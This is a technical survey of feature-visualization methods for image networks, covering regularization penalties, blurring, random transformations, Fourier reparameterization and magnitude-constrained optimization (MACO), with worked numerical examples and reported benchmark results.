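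The mode is a worse summary of realistic image densities. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) looked for the most probable images under diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in many small steps. Their sampler, which was biased towards high density, produced blank images when started from very noisy images, cartoon-like drawings from moderately noisy ones and blurry pictures from slightly noisy ones, although the training data contained no cartoons. Ordinary sampling never returned images of such high likelihood. Blurring a photograph raised its likelihood. Simpler images were also more likely in *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (2019), where the most likely handwritten digits were all 1s and the most likely small photographs had plain blue backgrounds.

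A more accurate prior does not guarantee that the optimum looks more like a photograph. If the search actually reached the maximum, an accurate density could pull it towards flat, simple pictures, and only the unit's response would counteract that pull.

Unlike Gaussian noise, photographs do not sit on a thin shell. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) describes the likelihoods of ImageNet photographs as widely spread, with sparse, simple scenes at the high end and dense textures at the low end. A photograph of a plain sky is very probable, so the Gaussian figure of 388 shows the direction of the problem but not its size for photographs. An image can also have the usual likelihood and still be unrealistic. *What makes an image realistic?* (2024) points out that every sequence of fair coin tosses of a given length is equally probable, so a test based on probability alone accepts a long run of all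 heads.

### The argument of Zhou and colleagues against existing methods

Zhou and colleagues examine how far the usual ways of explaining a unit depart from the tilted distribution, which they use as a standard. They focus on dataset examples (the real images that excite a unit most), optimization with penalties, and text-to-image models steered by an optimized prompt.

Choosing dataset examples by a threshold restricts p to images with s(x) > m. Suppose the scores of natural images follow a standard normal distribution and the experimenter keeps the top one in 1,000. The threshold is then 3.09, and the selected images have an average score of 3.37. The divergence of their distribution from p is log 1,000, or 6.91. A tilted distribution with the same average score has a divergence of only 5.67, because it can include images that score below the threshold, which make up about 39% of it.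 Raising the threshold by 0.1 would remove about 29% of the selected images.

Zhou and colleagues call the crowding near the threshold "boundary bias" and the sensitivity to the threshold's position "threshold instability". To assess threshold instability, they compare how fast each distribution changes as its mean activation rises. They measure the change by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of images. At a threshold of 3.09, the distribution of selected images changes about nine times as fast as the tilted distribution. They also prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between selections at two thresholds can be infinite, but even a few images that one selection contains and the other excludes are enough to make it so.

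These objections apply less well to the way researchers usually pick dataset examples. The top four images in a million do not barely activate the unit, even if their scores are close to that of the fifth. Zhou and colleagues have a separate argument for this case: as β grows, reweighting a finite collection puts all the weight on its top image or images, so the viewer sees a few extreme cases that may not represent the rest. That is a fair complaint about looking only at the top images, but showing images from several levels of activation would address much of it without any generated pictures.

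The normal distribution is also a poor model for many units that interest researchers. The main experiments of Zhou and colleagues concern features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to describe a network's activations with a few active features at a time, so each feature is usually zero at most positions. Suppose a feature is 0 on 999 of every 1,000 photographs and 10 on the remaining one. A tilted distribution with mean activation 5 gives half of its weight to images that lack the feature. With the mean at 9.9, 99% of the images contain it, but the tilted distribution is then almost the same as a random selection of real photographs with the feature. For a unit that is either on or off, the theory therefore leads to something very close to dataset examples.

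Their numerical comparison uses two-coordinate images drawn from four Gaussian clusters, with a score between 0 and 8 that depends only on the direction from the centre. At a mean score of 7, the total variation distance from p was 0.62 for the thresholded selection and 0.51 for the tilted distribution. At a mean score of 5, the distances were 0.20 and 0.15. The tilted distribution's advantage in divergence holds for any score, because it is by definition the distribution closest to p with a given mean. This makes its images more interpretable only if people understand images better the closer their distribution is to that of photographs, which Zhou and colleagues assume when they define interpretability as a small divergence from p.

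They object that penalties mix the regularizer's preferences with the unit's in the picture, for example by smoothing it too much, and that the search returns a mode instead of typical samples. The two-number example supports the first objection, although that objection applies to any prior, including p itself. The experiment adds little. Its regularizer rewards a high value of the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with the four clusters, so optimization landed far from p, as expected. A two-dimensional test also cannot show the gap between a mode and a typical sample, which appears only with many coordinates.

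The argument against prompt-guided generation is that a prompt can reach only some distributions. Take any q with mean activation at least m, and let β be the value at which q_β has mean exactly m. The identity above then gives

KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q_β‖p) + KL(q‖q_β),

with the image generator's own distribution in the role of p. If no prompt produces a distribution close to q_β, even the best prompt pays the extra amount KL(q‖q_β). The inequality does not tell us how large that amount is. In one trial on a sparse-autoencoder feature, a search over actual words reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. Prompts made of freely adjustable vectors, which need not correspond to any words, did much better: over 100 random features they averaged 15.34, against 16.51 for activation maximization. The bottleneck may be severe for words and mild for vectors, at least as far as activation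 goes.

Adding a second objective, such as agreement with a caption or confidence in a class, also shifts the target. The closest distribution is then proportional to p(x) exp(βs(x) + ηf(x)), where f is the added score and η is its weight. Unless the images already satisfy the second objective, satisfying it moves them away from images that reflect the unit alone.

Sampling from the tilted distribution is harder than defining it. Zhou and colleagues prove that a diffusion model could do so exactly given the right correction at every stage of denoising, but that correction generally cannot be computed. Their sampler, EnergyDPS, replaces it with the gradient of the activation on a rough estimate of the finished image, and they give no bound on the resulting error. EnergyDPS builds on diffusion posterior sampling, a method for restoring degraded images. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking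 Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, tested that method on enlarging ImageNet pictures eightfold and compared it with a model trained for the task. Judged against the trained model, the settings that gave good pictures steered less accurately than no steering at all, and 50 samples for the same input varied far less than the trained model's. They concluded that the method behaves more like a search for the most probable image than like sampling. This may not carry over unchanged to exciting a unit, but it raises the possibility that EnergyDPS partly returns the modes it was meant to avoid.

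Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that a natural-image prior can favour plausible pictures and miss evidence that matters to the network but does not look natural. For example, the unit with weights (1, 3) has its optimum under the prior at (100, 3), where the fine coordinate is barely visible. Yet changing that coordinate by 1 alters the response three times as much as changing the coarse one by 1. Someone studying how a small alteration to a photograph could mislead the network would learn more from the unnatural image.

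## Penalties, blurring and random transformations

Nobody has an exact formula for the density of natural images, so researchers who wanted recognizable pictures began with hand-made rules about pixels. Each rule targets a defect of the unconstrained search, such as extreme pixel values or fine noise, but usually suppresses some legitimate image content too.

### Limits on pixel values

Simonyan and colleagues looked for the image I that maximizes

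S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where S_c is the logit of class c, ‖I‖² is the sum of all squared pixel values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They had trained their network on images from which they first subtracted the average training image, so a value of zero stands for the average colour. The search started from an image of zeros, and they added the average image back to the result before showing it.

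In the four-pixel classifier from the beginning, a penalty with λ = 0.01 stops the search at w/(2λ). The resulting image, (10, −25, 5, 100), has a cat score of 216.1 and is still the cat weights multiplied by 50.

The penalty has a larger effect when many pixels have similar slopes. Raising a score by 10 through a single pixel with slope 1 adds 10² = 100 to the sum of squares, while getting the same increase by raising ten such pixels by 1 each adds only 10. The search therefore spreads its changes instead of pushing a few pixels to extremes. However, the penalty ignores how the values are arranged. A checkerboard that alternates between +5 and −5 receives the same penalty as an image with one half at +5 and the other at −5, so fine noise remains, at lower contrast. The penalty also reduces the contrast of strong highlights and deep shadows in legitimate content.

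Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, used a penalty that barely affects ordinary contrast. It divides the length of each pixel's colour vector, √(r² + g² + b²), by a typical value of 80, raises the result to the sixth power and sums over all pixels. A pixel at the typical value adds 1, one at half that value adds 0.016, and one at twice that value adds 64. They also capped this length at 160, but the cap was not enough without the penalty, because many pixels ended up at the limit. Some restriction of this kind is essential in networks without normalization layers, which rescale activations, because a larger range of pixel values raises the activation in proportion.

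### Decay, blurring and clipping weak pixels

Yosinski and colleagues wrote their priors as operations on the image instead of penalties in the objective. After each gradient step, the program replaces the image with a slightly more regular version of itself:

x ← r(x + η∇a(x)).

This form is more general than a penalty because r can be any operation, including one that is not the gradient of any penalty. They used four operations for r.

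L2 decay multiplies every pixel value by 1 − θ after each gradient step. This has nearly the same effect as the squared penalty, whose gradient step also shrinks the image by a fixed percentage. If the gradient g stays constant, the image stops growing at (1 − θ)ηg/θ, which for θ = 0.01 is 99 times the size of one gradient step. Halving the step size η halves this limit, so the same decay then regularizes the image more strongly.

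Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its surroundings. An image is a sum of waves of different lengths, and the blur shrinks short waves (high frequencies) much more than long ones. The table shows the effect of a blur with a standard deviation of one pixel. The last column assumes that each gradient step adds one unit to every wave and that a blur follows each step.

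| Wave length | Contrast left after 1 blur | Contrast left after 10 blurs | Size at which the wave stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 1.4% | 0% | 0.015 |
| 4 pixels | 29% | 0% | 0.41 |
| 8 pixels | 73% | 4.6% | 2.8 |
| 16 pixels | 93% | 46% | 12.5 |
| 64 pixels | 99.5% | 95% | 207 |

Under L2 decay with θ = 0.01, every wave would stop growing at 99. *Feature Visualization* accordingly describes blurring as an L2 penalty scaled by frequency. Blurring takes much more computing time than the other operations, so Yosinski and his coauthors included an option to blur only every few steps. This loses little because several small blurs add up to a larger one (four blurs of width 0.5 equal one of width 1).

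Blurring also weakens edges, because they consist partly of short waves. A picture made for a unit that responds to lettering or fine fur may therefore lack the detail that excites the unit. Olah and his coauthors report that a bilateral filter, which preserves edges, works slightly better. It gives more weight to nearby pixels of similar colour, so it smooths each side of an edge separately.

Decay and blur still leave weak patterns all over the image, because almost every pixel has some gradient and so changes slightly. One of the other two operations sets pixels with small values to zero, the average colour, and the other does the same to pixels that contribute little to the activation. A pixel's contribution is approximately its value times its gradient, summed over the three colour channels, so a single backward pass can estimate it for all pixels. Both operations clear the background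 around the main pattern, but they can also remove faint shading and context that affect the activation only in combination, since the estimate treats each pixel separately.

The team chose the strengths by random search, keeping the combinations of settings that proved useful. Each operation helped on its own, and combining them worked better. Because the team wanted pictures that people could interpret, the search could pass over settings that showed more accurately what a unit responds to but produced strange-looking pictures.

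### Penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels

A blur smooths the image after the fact, whereas a total-variation penalty charges for differences between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi use

R(x) = (1/(HWV^β)) Σ ((x(v, u+1) − x(v, u))² + (x(v+1, u) − x(v, u))²)^(β/2),

where v and u are the row and column, H and W are the height and width of the image, V is the typical size of the difference between neighbours, and the sum runs over all positions and colours. The exponent β determines what kind of smoothness the penalty favours.

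Suppose a row of pixels has to rise from 0 to 10. With β = 1, the standard total variation, the penalty is the same for a sharp edge (one jump of 10) and a gradual ramp (ten steps of 1), 10 in both cases. With β = 2, the penalty is 100 for the edge but still 10 for the ramp, so the search turns edges into ramps and the picture becomes blurry.

The sharper option, β = 1, can produce spikes in the image. Its penalty on a bright patch depends on the length of the patch's outline. Leaving out the scaling constants, the penalty is about 34 for a single pixel raised by 10 and about 394 for a 10 × 10 block raised by the same amount. If a network samples the image at certain positions, a tiny spot at each position provides the right value with the smallest penalty. Mahendran and Vedaldi saw such spikes at β = 1 when they reconstructed an image from a layer's activations, but not at β = 1.5 or β =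 2. They settled on β = 2.

Exponents below 1 better match the differences between neighbouring pixels in real photographs, which have many nearly flat areas and a few sharp edges. But they would make the spikes worse and the picture less realistic, because the search exploits patterns that receive a low penalty.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also tested how much regularization people prefer. They took 25 photographs, recorded the activations that each produced at four layers of AlexNet, and searched for images that reproduced those activations with no, weak or strong regularization. Thirteen people saw two versions at a time and chose the one whose content was easier to understand. They preferred at least some regularization at every layer, and clearly preferred the strong setting for very deep layers. Strong regularization made the reconstructed activations less accurate at early layers but had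 little or no effect at deep layers.

A smoothness penalty thus seems to do more harm in early layers, which respond to the fine detail it removes, than in the deepest layers, where much of that detail makes no difference. The experiment concerned reconstruction, where a target photograph limits the result, so its numbers need not hold for activation maximization. Also, the participants judged which picture was easier to understand, not whether it reflected the network.

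### Jitter and the search at several scales

Mordvintsev and colleagues contributed two further techniques in the work that became known as DeepDream. One of them, jitter, shifts the image by a random number of pixels before each step.

The second method searches at several scales, optimizing a small image, enlarging the result and continuing on the larger version. Each neuron in AlexNet's last pooling layer depends on a square of 195 × 195 pixels, which covers about three quarters of a 227 × 227 image but only a twelfth of an image three times as wide and tall. The early rounds can therefore form large shapes, and the later ones add detail. Enlarging the image also smooths it, so it works as an occasional blur.

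Many DeepDream pictures target a whole layer. The objective is the sum of the layer's squared activations, and the gradient of a² is 2a∇a, so a neuron with activation 10 has ten times the weight in the gradient of one with activation 1. When the search starts from a photograph, it exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to there.

### Averaging the response over random transformations

Jitter changes the objective as well as the procedure. Mahendran and Vedaldi write it as an average over shifts, and the same formula covers rotations and changes of scale. The search looks for the image x with the largest value of

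E_τ[a(τ(x))],

where τ is a random transformation and E_τ is the average over all of them. Computing the full average at every step would be slow, so the program draws one transformation per step. The gradient for a random transformation equals, on average, the gradient of the full objective.

This requirement is called transformation robustness. The 2 × 2 filter from the discussion of checkerboards, which has a single weight of −1, shows why a pattern tuned to exact pixel positions does badly when the image is transformed. The table gives the filter's output per block, away from the border, for the fine grid that a gradient step produced in that discussion and for a plain image in which every pixel rises to 1.1.

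| Image | No shift | One pixel sideways | One pixel down | Both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Fine grid, 1.1 and 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| All pixels 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Without shifts, the grid scores higher than the plain image. After any shift, the 0.9 no longer falls on the weight of −1 and the grid loses its advantage, so the plain image has the higher average score. Averaged over the shifts, the slope is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5 for every pixel, so the gradient contains no grid. Mahendran and Vedaldi similarly argue that jitter counteracts the coarse sampling in a network's early layers. Jitter produced larger and crisper structures in AlexNet's picture for the class "tree frog".

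Rotation and scaling move different parts of the image by different amounts, so a pattern spread over the whole image cannot stay aligned with the network's grid. A 5° rotation moves a pixel that is 100 pixels from the centre by almost 9 pixels, and a 5% enlargement moves it by 5. Both also require interpolation, because most pixels land between grid positions. Halfway between a pixel at +1 and a neighbour at −1, the interpolated value is 0, so the finest patterns fade before they reach the network.

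Unlike blurring, small shifts do not penalize fine detail as such. If a unit responds to fur regardless of where each hair lies, shifting the picture by a few pixels does not change the response, and the texture can stay. Random transformations mainly constrain the pictures for units that are sensitive to position, angle or size. If a unit responds only to lines at one exact angle, random rotation leads to a picture that still works tolerably when rotated slightly. This is not guaranteed, because the search maximizes the average response, and a pattern that fails under most transformations can still be chosen if its response under the others is high enough.

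Mahendran and Vedaldi set the range of shifts to a quarter of the unit's stride, the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions at that layer. For the class outputs of AlexNet the stride is 32 pixels, so the shifts run from 0 to 7. Olah and his coauthors used a larger set of transformations, in this order at every step:

1. Add a border of 16 pixels.
2. Shift the image by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
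4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Cut the border off.

"Feature Visualization" (Olah et al., 2017) found that even small random transformations are very effective, especially when combined with a general way of limiting high frequencies. For most of its images, that limit came from optimizing Fourier coefficients instead of pixels.

Transformations can also serve as the only prior. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) used the default transformations of Lucid, the software library that Olah's team released, to visualize groups of neurons in ImageNet networks. It optimized pixels directly for 100 steps with no penalty.

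### The full loop

With penalties and transformations together, the objective is

E_τ[a(τ(x))] − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x),

where TV is the total variation. A search that also uses the operations of Yosinski and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Fill the image x with random noise.
2. Draw a random transformation τ and compute τ(x).
3. Run τ(x) through the network and read off the unit's activation.
4. Back-propagate through the network and through the transformation to get a slope for each pixel of x.
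5. Subtract the slopes of the two penalties, 2λ₁x and λ₂∇TV(x).
6. Move x a small step in the resulting direction.
7. Apply any direct operations to x, such as decay, a blur every few steps, or setting weak pixels to zero.
8. Bring pixel values that are out of range back to the limit.
9. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

Without a transformation, the result is x itself. Few searches use every step, and some operations duplicate each other, as decay and the squared penalty do. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ must be chosen carefully because units differ greatly in the size of their activations, so a penalty that barely affects one unit can overwhelm another. Mahendran and Vedaldi scaled their penalties so that a reasonable image scores about 1 on each. They also divided the activation by the largest value the unit reaches on ImageNet's validation images, and by the square of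 the width of the region it depends on. One set of weights then worked for all the units they visualized in this way.

Researchers still use this recipe. *SALVE*, from December 2025, applies it to features that a sparse autoencoder found in the activations of a convolutional network, a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes). The objective includes both penalties. Each round adds a 16-pixel border to the image, shifts it by up to 8 pixels, scales and rotates it, and crops it to 224 × 224 pixels. The transformed image then goes through the network and the autoencoder's encoder, which outputs the feature's activation. For a feature linked to golf balls, the noise first turned into circular shapes and then into objects with the dimpled texture of a golf ball.

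*SALVE* uses total variation with β = 1, the version that produced spikes for Mahendran and Vedaldi. The random transformations probably help against spikes, since a spike works only at positions that the network samples. The golf-ball picture is fairly weak evidence about the feature by itself. *SALVE* had already selected the feature for its strong activity on photographs of golf balls, so it confirmed an expectation. The picture does show that the feature responds to the ball's texture, which class labels alone would not reveal.

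### What regularization did to the fooling images

In their 2014 work on fooling images, Nguyen and his coauthors tried three versions of regularization in their gradient search. The first used L2 decay of 1% per step. The second used 0.1% decay, a slight blur and removal of the weakest fifth of the pixels. The third kept this combination but used a smaller step size and somewhat more blur. All three gave more recognizable pictures than the unregularized search. In the third version, some pictures were clearer, but many classes never reached 99% confidence, partly because the smaller step size weakened the gradient updates without weakening the decay and blur.

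With 1% decay, confidence fell from 99.99% to an average of 98.591%. The odds fell from 9,999:1 to about 70:1, a loss of about 5 points in the target logit's lead. The true loss may be larger, because the team stopped the unregularized search at 99.99% and could have gone further. Softmax confidence is a poor measure of how much a prior reduces that lead, since it hardly changes once one class is well ahead.

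### Recognizable parts without whole objects

All of these priors concern pixel values, neighbouring pixels or small movements, so none of them favours a complete object over scattered pieces of one. Nguyen and colleagues observe in their survey that an image for "bell pepper" may show several segments of pepper spread across the picture. Mahendran and Vedaldi recognized parts of the target in every class picture they examined, but the pictures were fragmented and scrambled. They took this to mean that the network tolerates occlusion and changes of pose. Nguyen and colleagues add that the search itself might be responsible, because coordinating changes to individual pixels across a whole image is hard, while adding another piece of pepper easily raises the activation.

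Some researchers added further rules to encourage whole objects. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) confined changes mostly to the centre of the image and started the search from an average of training images instead of noise. A starting image can act as a prior because part of its layout may remain after the search. The survey concludes that such rules improve the overall layout somewhat, but still leave the images far from realistic and add more settings to choose.

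Differences between networks under the same priors are easier to interpret than a single picture. With nearly identical settings, Mahendran and Vedaldi got sharper class pictures from VGG-M, which samples the image more densely, than from AlexNet. Pictures from the much deeper VGG-VD-16 concentrated on larger objects and showed the feather pattern of a bird and the rough skin of a frog. Because the networks shared a prior, these differences must come largely from the networks themselves.

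### From no constraint to real photographs

Olah and his coauthors order the methods by how strongly they constrain the image, from unregularized search through penalties on high frequencies, transformation robustness and learned priors to dataset examples. Pictures from unregularized search contain nothing that merely tends to appear alongside what the unit detects, but they resemble adversarial examples and have little connection to how the network behaves on real images. Dataset examples are realistic but may mislead by including such incidental content.

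Nguyen and colleagues' survey gives the example of a unit excited by a photograph of a bird on a branch, which doesn't show whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. A small set of top photographs can also miss some of what a unit responds to. Yosinski and his coauthors found a channel in AlexNet's fifth layer whose nine most activating photographs all featured dog faces. When they showed the network other pictures, the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket. The optimized images hinted at this, but none of the nine photographs contained flowers.

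The ordering describes typical uses, since the strength of each method is adjustable. A heavy blur restricts the image far more than a one-pixel shift. The methods also cause different kinds of error. Like the smoothness rule in the dumbbell example, penalties and transformations contain no information about objects, so their errors are mostly omissions, such as missing edges and fine texture, with some colour spreading into neighbouring pixels that the unit ignores.

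## Changing the coordinates of the search

Changing the parameterization, the set of numbers that describes the image, can make a search return more natural pictures even when it maximizes the activation alone, with no penalty or blurring. The choice of parameterization affects the direction of every step. Pixel values are one option, but any description works if back-propagation can continue through it. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), a follow-up to *Feature Visualization*, presents this choice as an under-explored tool for visualizing networks.

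### How coordinates steer a search

Suppose the program stores a vector z and computes the image as x = Lz, where L is a fixed invertible matrix. If g is the gradient with respect to the pixels, back-propagation through L gives the gradient Lᵀg with respect to z. A gradient step of size η in z therefore changes the image by ηLLᵀg instead of ηg. If LLᵀ equals Σ, the covariance of natural images, the image moves along Σg.

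The earlier example, a two-number image with variances 100 and 1 and a unit with weights (1, 3), shows the effect. Suppose the activation now peaks where x₁ + 3x₂ = 10, so that every image on this line is an optimum. Starting from a blank image, a search in the original coordinates moves along (1, 3) and ends at (1, 3). A search in the new coordinates moves along (100, 3) and ends at about (9.17, 0.28). Both images reach the maximum activation, but the Gaussian penalty is 4.5 for the first and 0.46 for the second. The second is the most probable optimum under the Gaussian prior, although the objective contains no prior.

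Optimization researchers call this preconditioning. Because L is invertible, every image still has exactly one description and the same activation, so the set of optima stays the same. However, preconditioning changes each optimum's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the search ends there.

If there is a single optimum, changing the coordinates changes only the path and speed of the search. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (2018) gives an example in which x moves downhill from 2 towards a minimum at 1. At first, x falls at a rate of 2 if the search follows the slope with respect to x and 16 if it follows the slope with respect to √x, but both searches end at 1.

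### Fourier coefficients and decorrelated colours

As a first guess, Olah and his coauthors recommend coordinates in which the values describing natural images are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Pixel values are strongly correlated because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. Fourier coefficients, which give the strength and position of each wave in the image, come closer to being uncorrelated. If the correlation between neighbouring pixels is the same everywhere in the image, the coefficients of different waves are uncorrelated.

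In photographs, the power of a wave falls roughly with the square of its frequency. To compensate, the program stores a number of similar size for each wave and divides it by the frequency when it draws the image. A wave of 2 pixels has 32 times the frequency of a wave of 64 pixels, so the same change in the stored number alters the image 1/32 as much. The gradient with respect to the stored number shrinks by the same factor, so if the activation is equally sensitive to both waves, plain gradient ascent moves the short wave 1/1,024 as far. Olah and his coauthors used Adam, an optimizer that evens out the step sizes of the stored numbers, which leaves a factor of roughly 1/32.

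The three colour values of a pixel are also correlated. Suppose each has variance 1 and each pair has covariance 0.9. If the slope for a pixel is (1, 0, 0), a search on the raw colours makes it redder, while a search in decorrelated colours moves it along (1, 0.9, 0.9), which is nearly grey. Olah and his coauthors measured the correlations in the training set and computed the colour matrix L from them by Cholesky decomposition, a standard way of factoring a covariance matrix.

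Olah and his coauthors usually ran 2,560 steps in these coordinates. The pictures looked much better to them and developed faster than without the change of coordinates, but they cautioned that a fair comparison is difficult because the result depends on each search's settings. Other coordinates or measures of distance can make matters worse. For example, if a step may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, the best step changes every pixel by that full amount, however small its gradient. They found that this increases high frequencies.

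### Should a choice of coordinates count as a prior?

A search without a regularizer treats all images in the pixel range as equally likely, and a linear change of coordinates keeps them equally likely. The most probable image stays the same, so in this sense the new coordinates add no prior. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) extends this to nonlinear changes. Changing coordinates never moves the maxima of an ordinary function, and it seems to move the modes of a probability density only if one ignores how the new coordinates stretch distances.

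In practice, a search returns one of many optima or stops before reaching any. The coordinates affect which image it returns, and Olah and his coauthors set them using the statistics of photographs. Such coordinates therefore fit the broad definition of a natural-image prior, although the strength of their effect is not fixed.

Blurring caps the size of short waves, whereas scaled Fourier coordinates only slow their growth. With a one-pixel blur after every step, the amplitude of a 2-pixel wave stops growing at 0.015 times the size of one gradient step. Suppose that plain gradient ascent in the scaled Fourier coordinates increases the amplitude of a 64-pixel wave by one unit per step. The 2-pixel wave then grows by about 0.001 per step, passes 0.015 after 16 steps and keeps growing as long as the gradient favours it.

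Olah and his coauthors were unsure whether their coordinates regularize the image or only speed up the search. The ordinary search kept producing better pictures as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so it may just have been slow. But with all other regularizers off, the new coordinates seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns.

Both effects are possible even with two numbers. When a whole line of images is optimal, as above, the choice of coordinates changes the result however long the search runs. If the activation instead rises without limit and both numbers must stay between −20 and 20, both searches reach (20, 20), and the pictures differ only if the search stops early. A deep network could behave either way, depending on the unit. Zhu and Cangelosi, who used Fourier coordinates in 2025, still claimed only that these coordinates could alter the basins of attraction.

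The weak preference for low frequencies seems to fail on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used Olah's coordinates to make ten pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer, then averaged the strength at each frequency. The pictures had much more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs. They did not see this in older networks such as LeNet and VGG, and suspected that the boost for low frequencies stops working when a network is too deep.

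### Fixing the strength of every wave

Fel and colleagues responded with a hard constraint, which they call magnitude constrained optimization, or MACO. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which says how far it is shifted. MACO fixes all the magnitudes at values typical of photographs and searches only over the phases:

1. Compute the magnitude of every wave in a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet, and average over the photographs. The result, r, needs computing only once.
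2. Give each wave a random phase φ between −π and π.
3. Draw the image with magnitudes r and phases φ.
4. Add random noise to the image, cut out a random part (about 25% of the image on average) and resize it.
5. Run the result through the network, back-propagate the activation to the phases and change them a little in the direction that raises it.
6. Return to step 3, for 256 rounds in total.

This halves the number of values to search over, and there is no penalty weight to tune. It also removes images from the search, which a change of coordinates does not do. The search can no longer produce an image with a strong fine grid, however much that image would excite the unit.

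Fel and colleagues chose to optimize phase because psychophysics experiments suggest that people recognize objects mainly by it. The evidence is not uniform, since one of the five works they cite describes rapid scene categorization in its title as "an amplitude-based process". Still, magnitudes alone are a modest prior. The starting image, which has natural magnitudes and random phases, is a cloudy texture without objects, so a shape appears only when the search aligns the phases of many waves.

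Fixing the magnitudes also keeps MACO away from the blank image, which is the most probable image under a Gaussian prior. Every image MACO can produce has the same energy, or sum of squared pixel values. Erhan and colleagues also held the norm constant in 2009, but MACO fixes the energy of each wave separately. In this respect its images are closer to typical samples from the prior than to the mode. The drawback is that every image must contain this much energy, even if the unit responds to only a small part of the image.

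A transparency map helps the viewer see mainly the parts of the image that mattered during the search. Back-propagation computes the gradient for every pixel on its way to the phases, so the program can add up the sizes of these gradients without another backward pass. Areas where the total is small become transparent.

### Measuring the pictures

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with Olah's Fourier coordinates and with a search on pixels, both using the ten transformations from the Lucid library. They made pictures for 500 ImageNet classes on each of three networks, the vision transformers FlexiViT and ViT and the convolutional network ResNetV2, and used three measures:

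- The plausibility score is the distance from a picture to the nearest photograph of its class, computed from activations in the network's intermediate layers. Lower is better.
- The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares the whole set of pictures with a set of photographs, using the activations of a separate network, Inception v3. Lower is better.
- The transferability score is the accuracy of six other classifiers in naming the class for which a picture was made. The table gives the average over the six.

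| Measure and network | Pixels | Fourier | MACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, FlexiViT | 1,866 | 1,815 | 1,473 |
| Plausibility, ViT | 1,920 | 1,817 | 1,097 |
| Plausibility, ResNetV2 | 1,933 | 1,837 | 1,248 |
| FID, FlexiViT | 247.12 | 250.25 | 230.68 |
| FID, ViT | 268.59 | 257.81 | 241.68 |
| FID, ResNetV2 | 346.41 | 318.15 | 312.66 |
| Transferability, FlexiViT | not reported | 39.7% | 80.8% |
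| Transferability, ViT | not reported | 40.0% | 64.0% |
| Transferability, ResNetV2 | not reported | 37.7% | 91.3% |

MACO does best on every measure. Compared with Fourier coordinates, it reduces the plausibility distance by 19% to 40% but the FID by only 2% to 8%. Preconditioning alone achieved little on these networks by these measures. Switching from pixels to Fourier coordinates isolates its effect, since both searches used the same transformations. The switch improved plausibility by only 3% to 5% and made the FID slightly worse on FlexiViT.

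The transferability results suggest that MACO's pictures contain features that many networks associate with the class. That is better than a pattern fitted to one network's weights, but it doesn't show that the network under study relies on those features. All three measures reward resemblance to photographs or to what networks learn from photographs, so a strong prior can improve the scores without making the picture more faithful. Fel and colleagues left learned priors out of the comparison because a generator trained on photographs would automatically score well on realism.

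### Which part of MACO does the work?

MACO also used different transformations from the other two methods, so the comparison above does not isolate the effect of fixing the magnitudes. Fel and colleagues removed the parts of MACO one after another on FlexiViT. The scores from this test are on a different scale from those in the main comparison, so they can be compared only with each other.

| Version | Plausibility | FID | Logit |
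|---|---|---|---|
| Complete MACO | 571.68 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without the transparency map | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier with its transformations | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

The rows without transformations best isolate the effect of fixing the magnitudes. In those rows, MACO's plausibility is 4% better than the Fourier search's but its FID is 4% worse, so by these scores fixing the magnitudes alone adds almost nothing.

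The crops matter much more. Removing them raises the FID by 91 points, probably because they force each part of the picture to excite the unit by itself. Also removing the noise adds another 25 points. The ten transformations of the Fourier search lower its FID by 53.5 points, while MACO's two lower its FID by 116. Fixed magnitudes and crops may work especially well together, or crops may be a better transformation. The ablation does not include a Fourier search with MACO's crops and noise, which would separate these explanations.

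The last column shows that removing the transformations (crops and noise) more than doubles MACO's logit, from 5.05 to 11.7. Fel and colleagues interpret this as an inherent trade-off between realism and activation. The trade-off does not hold across methods, however, because complete MACO does better than the Fourier search with transformations on both realism and logit.

### When a natural spectrum hides the answer

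Fixing the magnitudes also discards information about the unit. Suppose a linear unit has weights (1, 3) and the magnitudes of the two coordinates are fixed at 10 and 1. The search can choose only the signs, so the best image is (10, 1). A unit with weights (0.001, 3) gets exactly the same image, although it almost ignores the first, coarse coordinate. For a linear unit, MACO shows where each wave should lie but not how strongly the unit responds to it. Deep networks are not linear, and the random transformations add further complications, but the example shows how a natural spectrum can make a unit that detects fine texture look like one that detects large shapes.

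Fel and colleagues acknowledged a related limit in 2023, and Fel repeats it in his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024). An informative picture may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images, particularly to reveal spurious features, which a network uses although they are not part of the object. Such a picture might score worse on all the measures above. Fel also notes that realistic pictures do not necessarily explain a network well.

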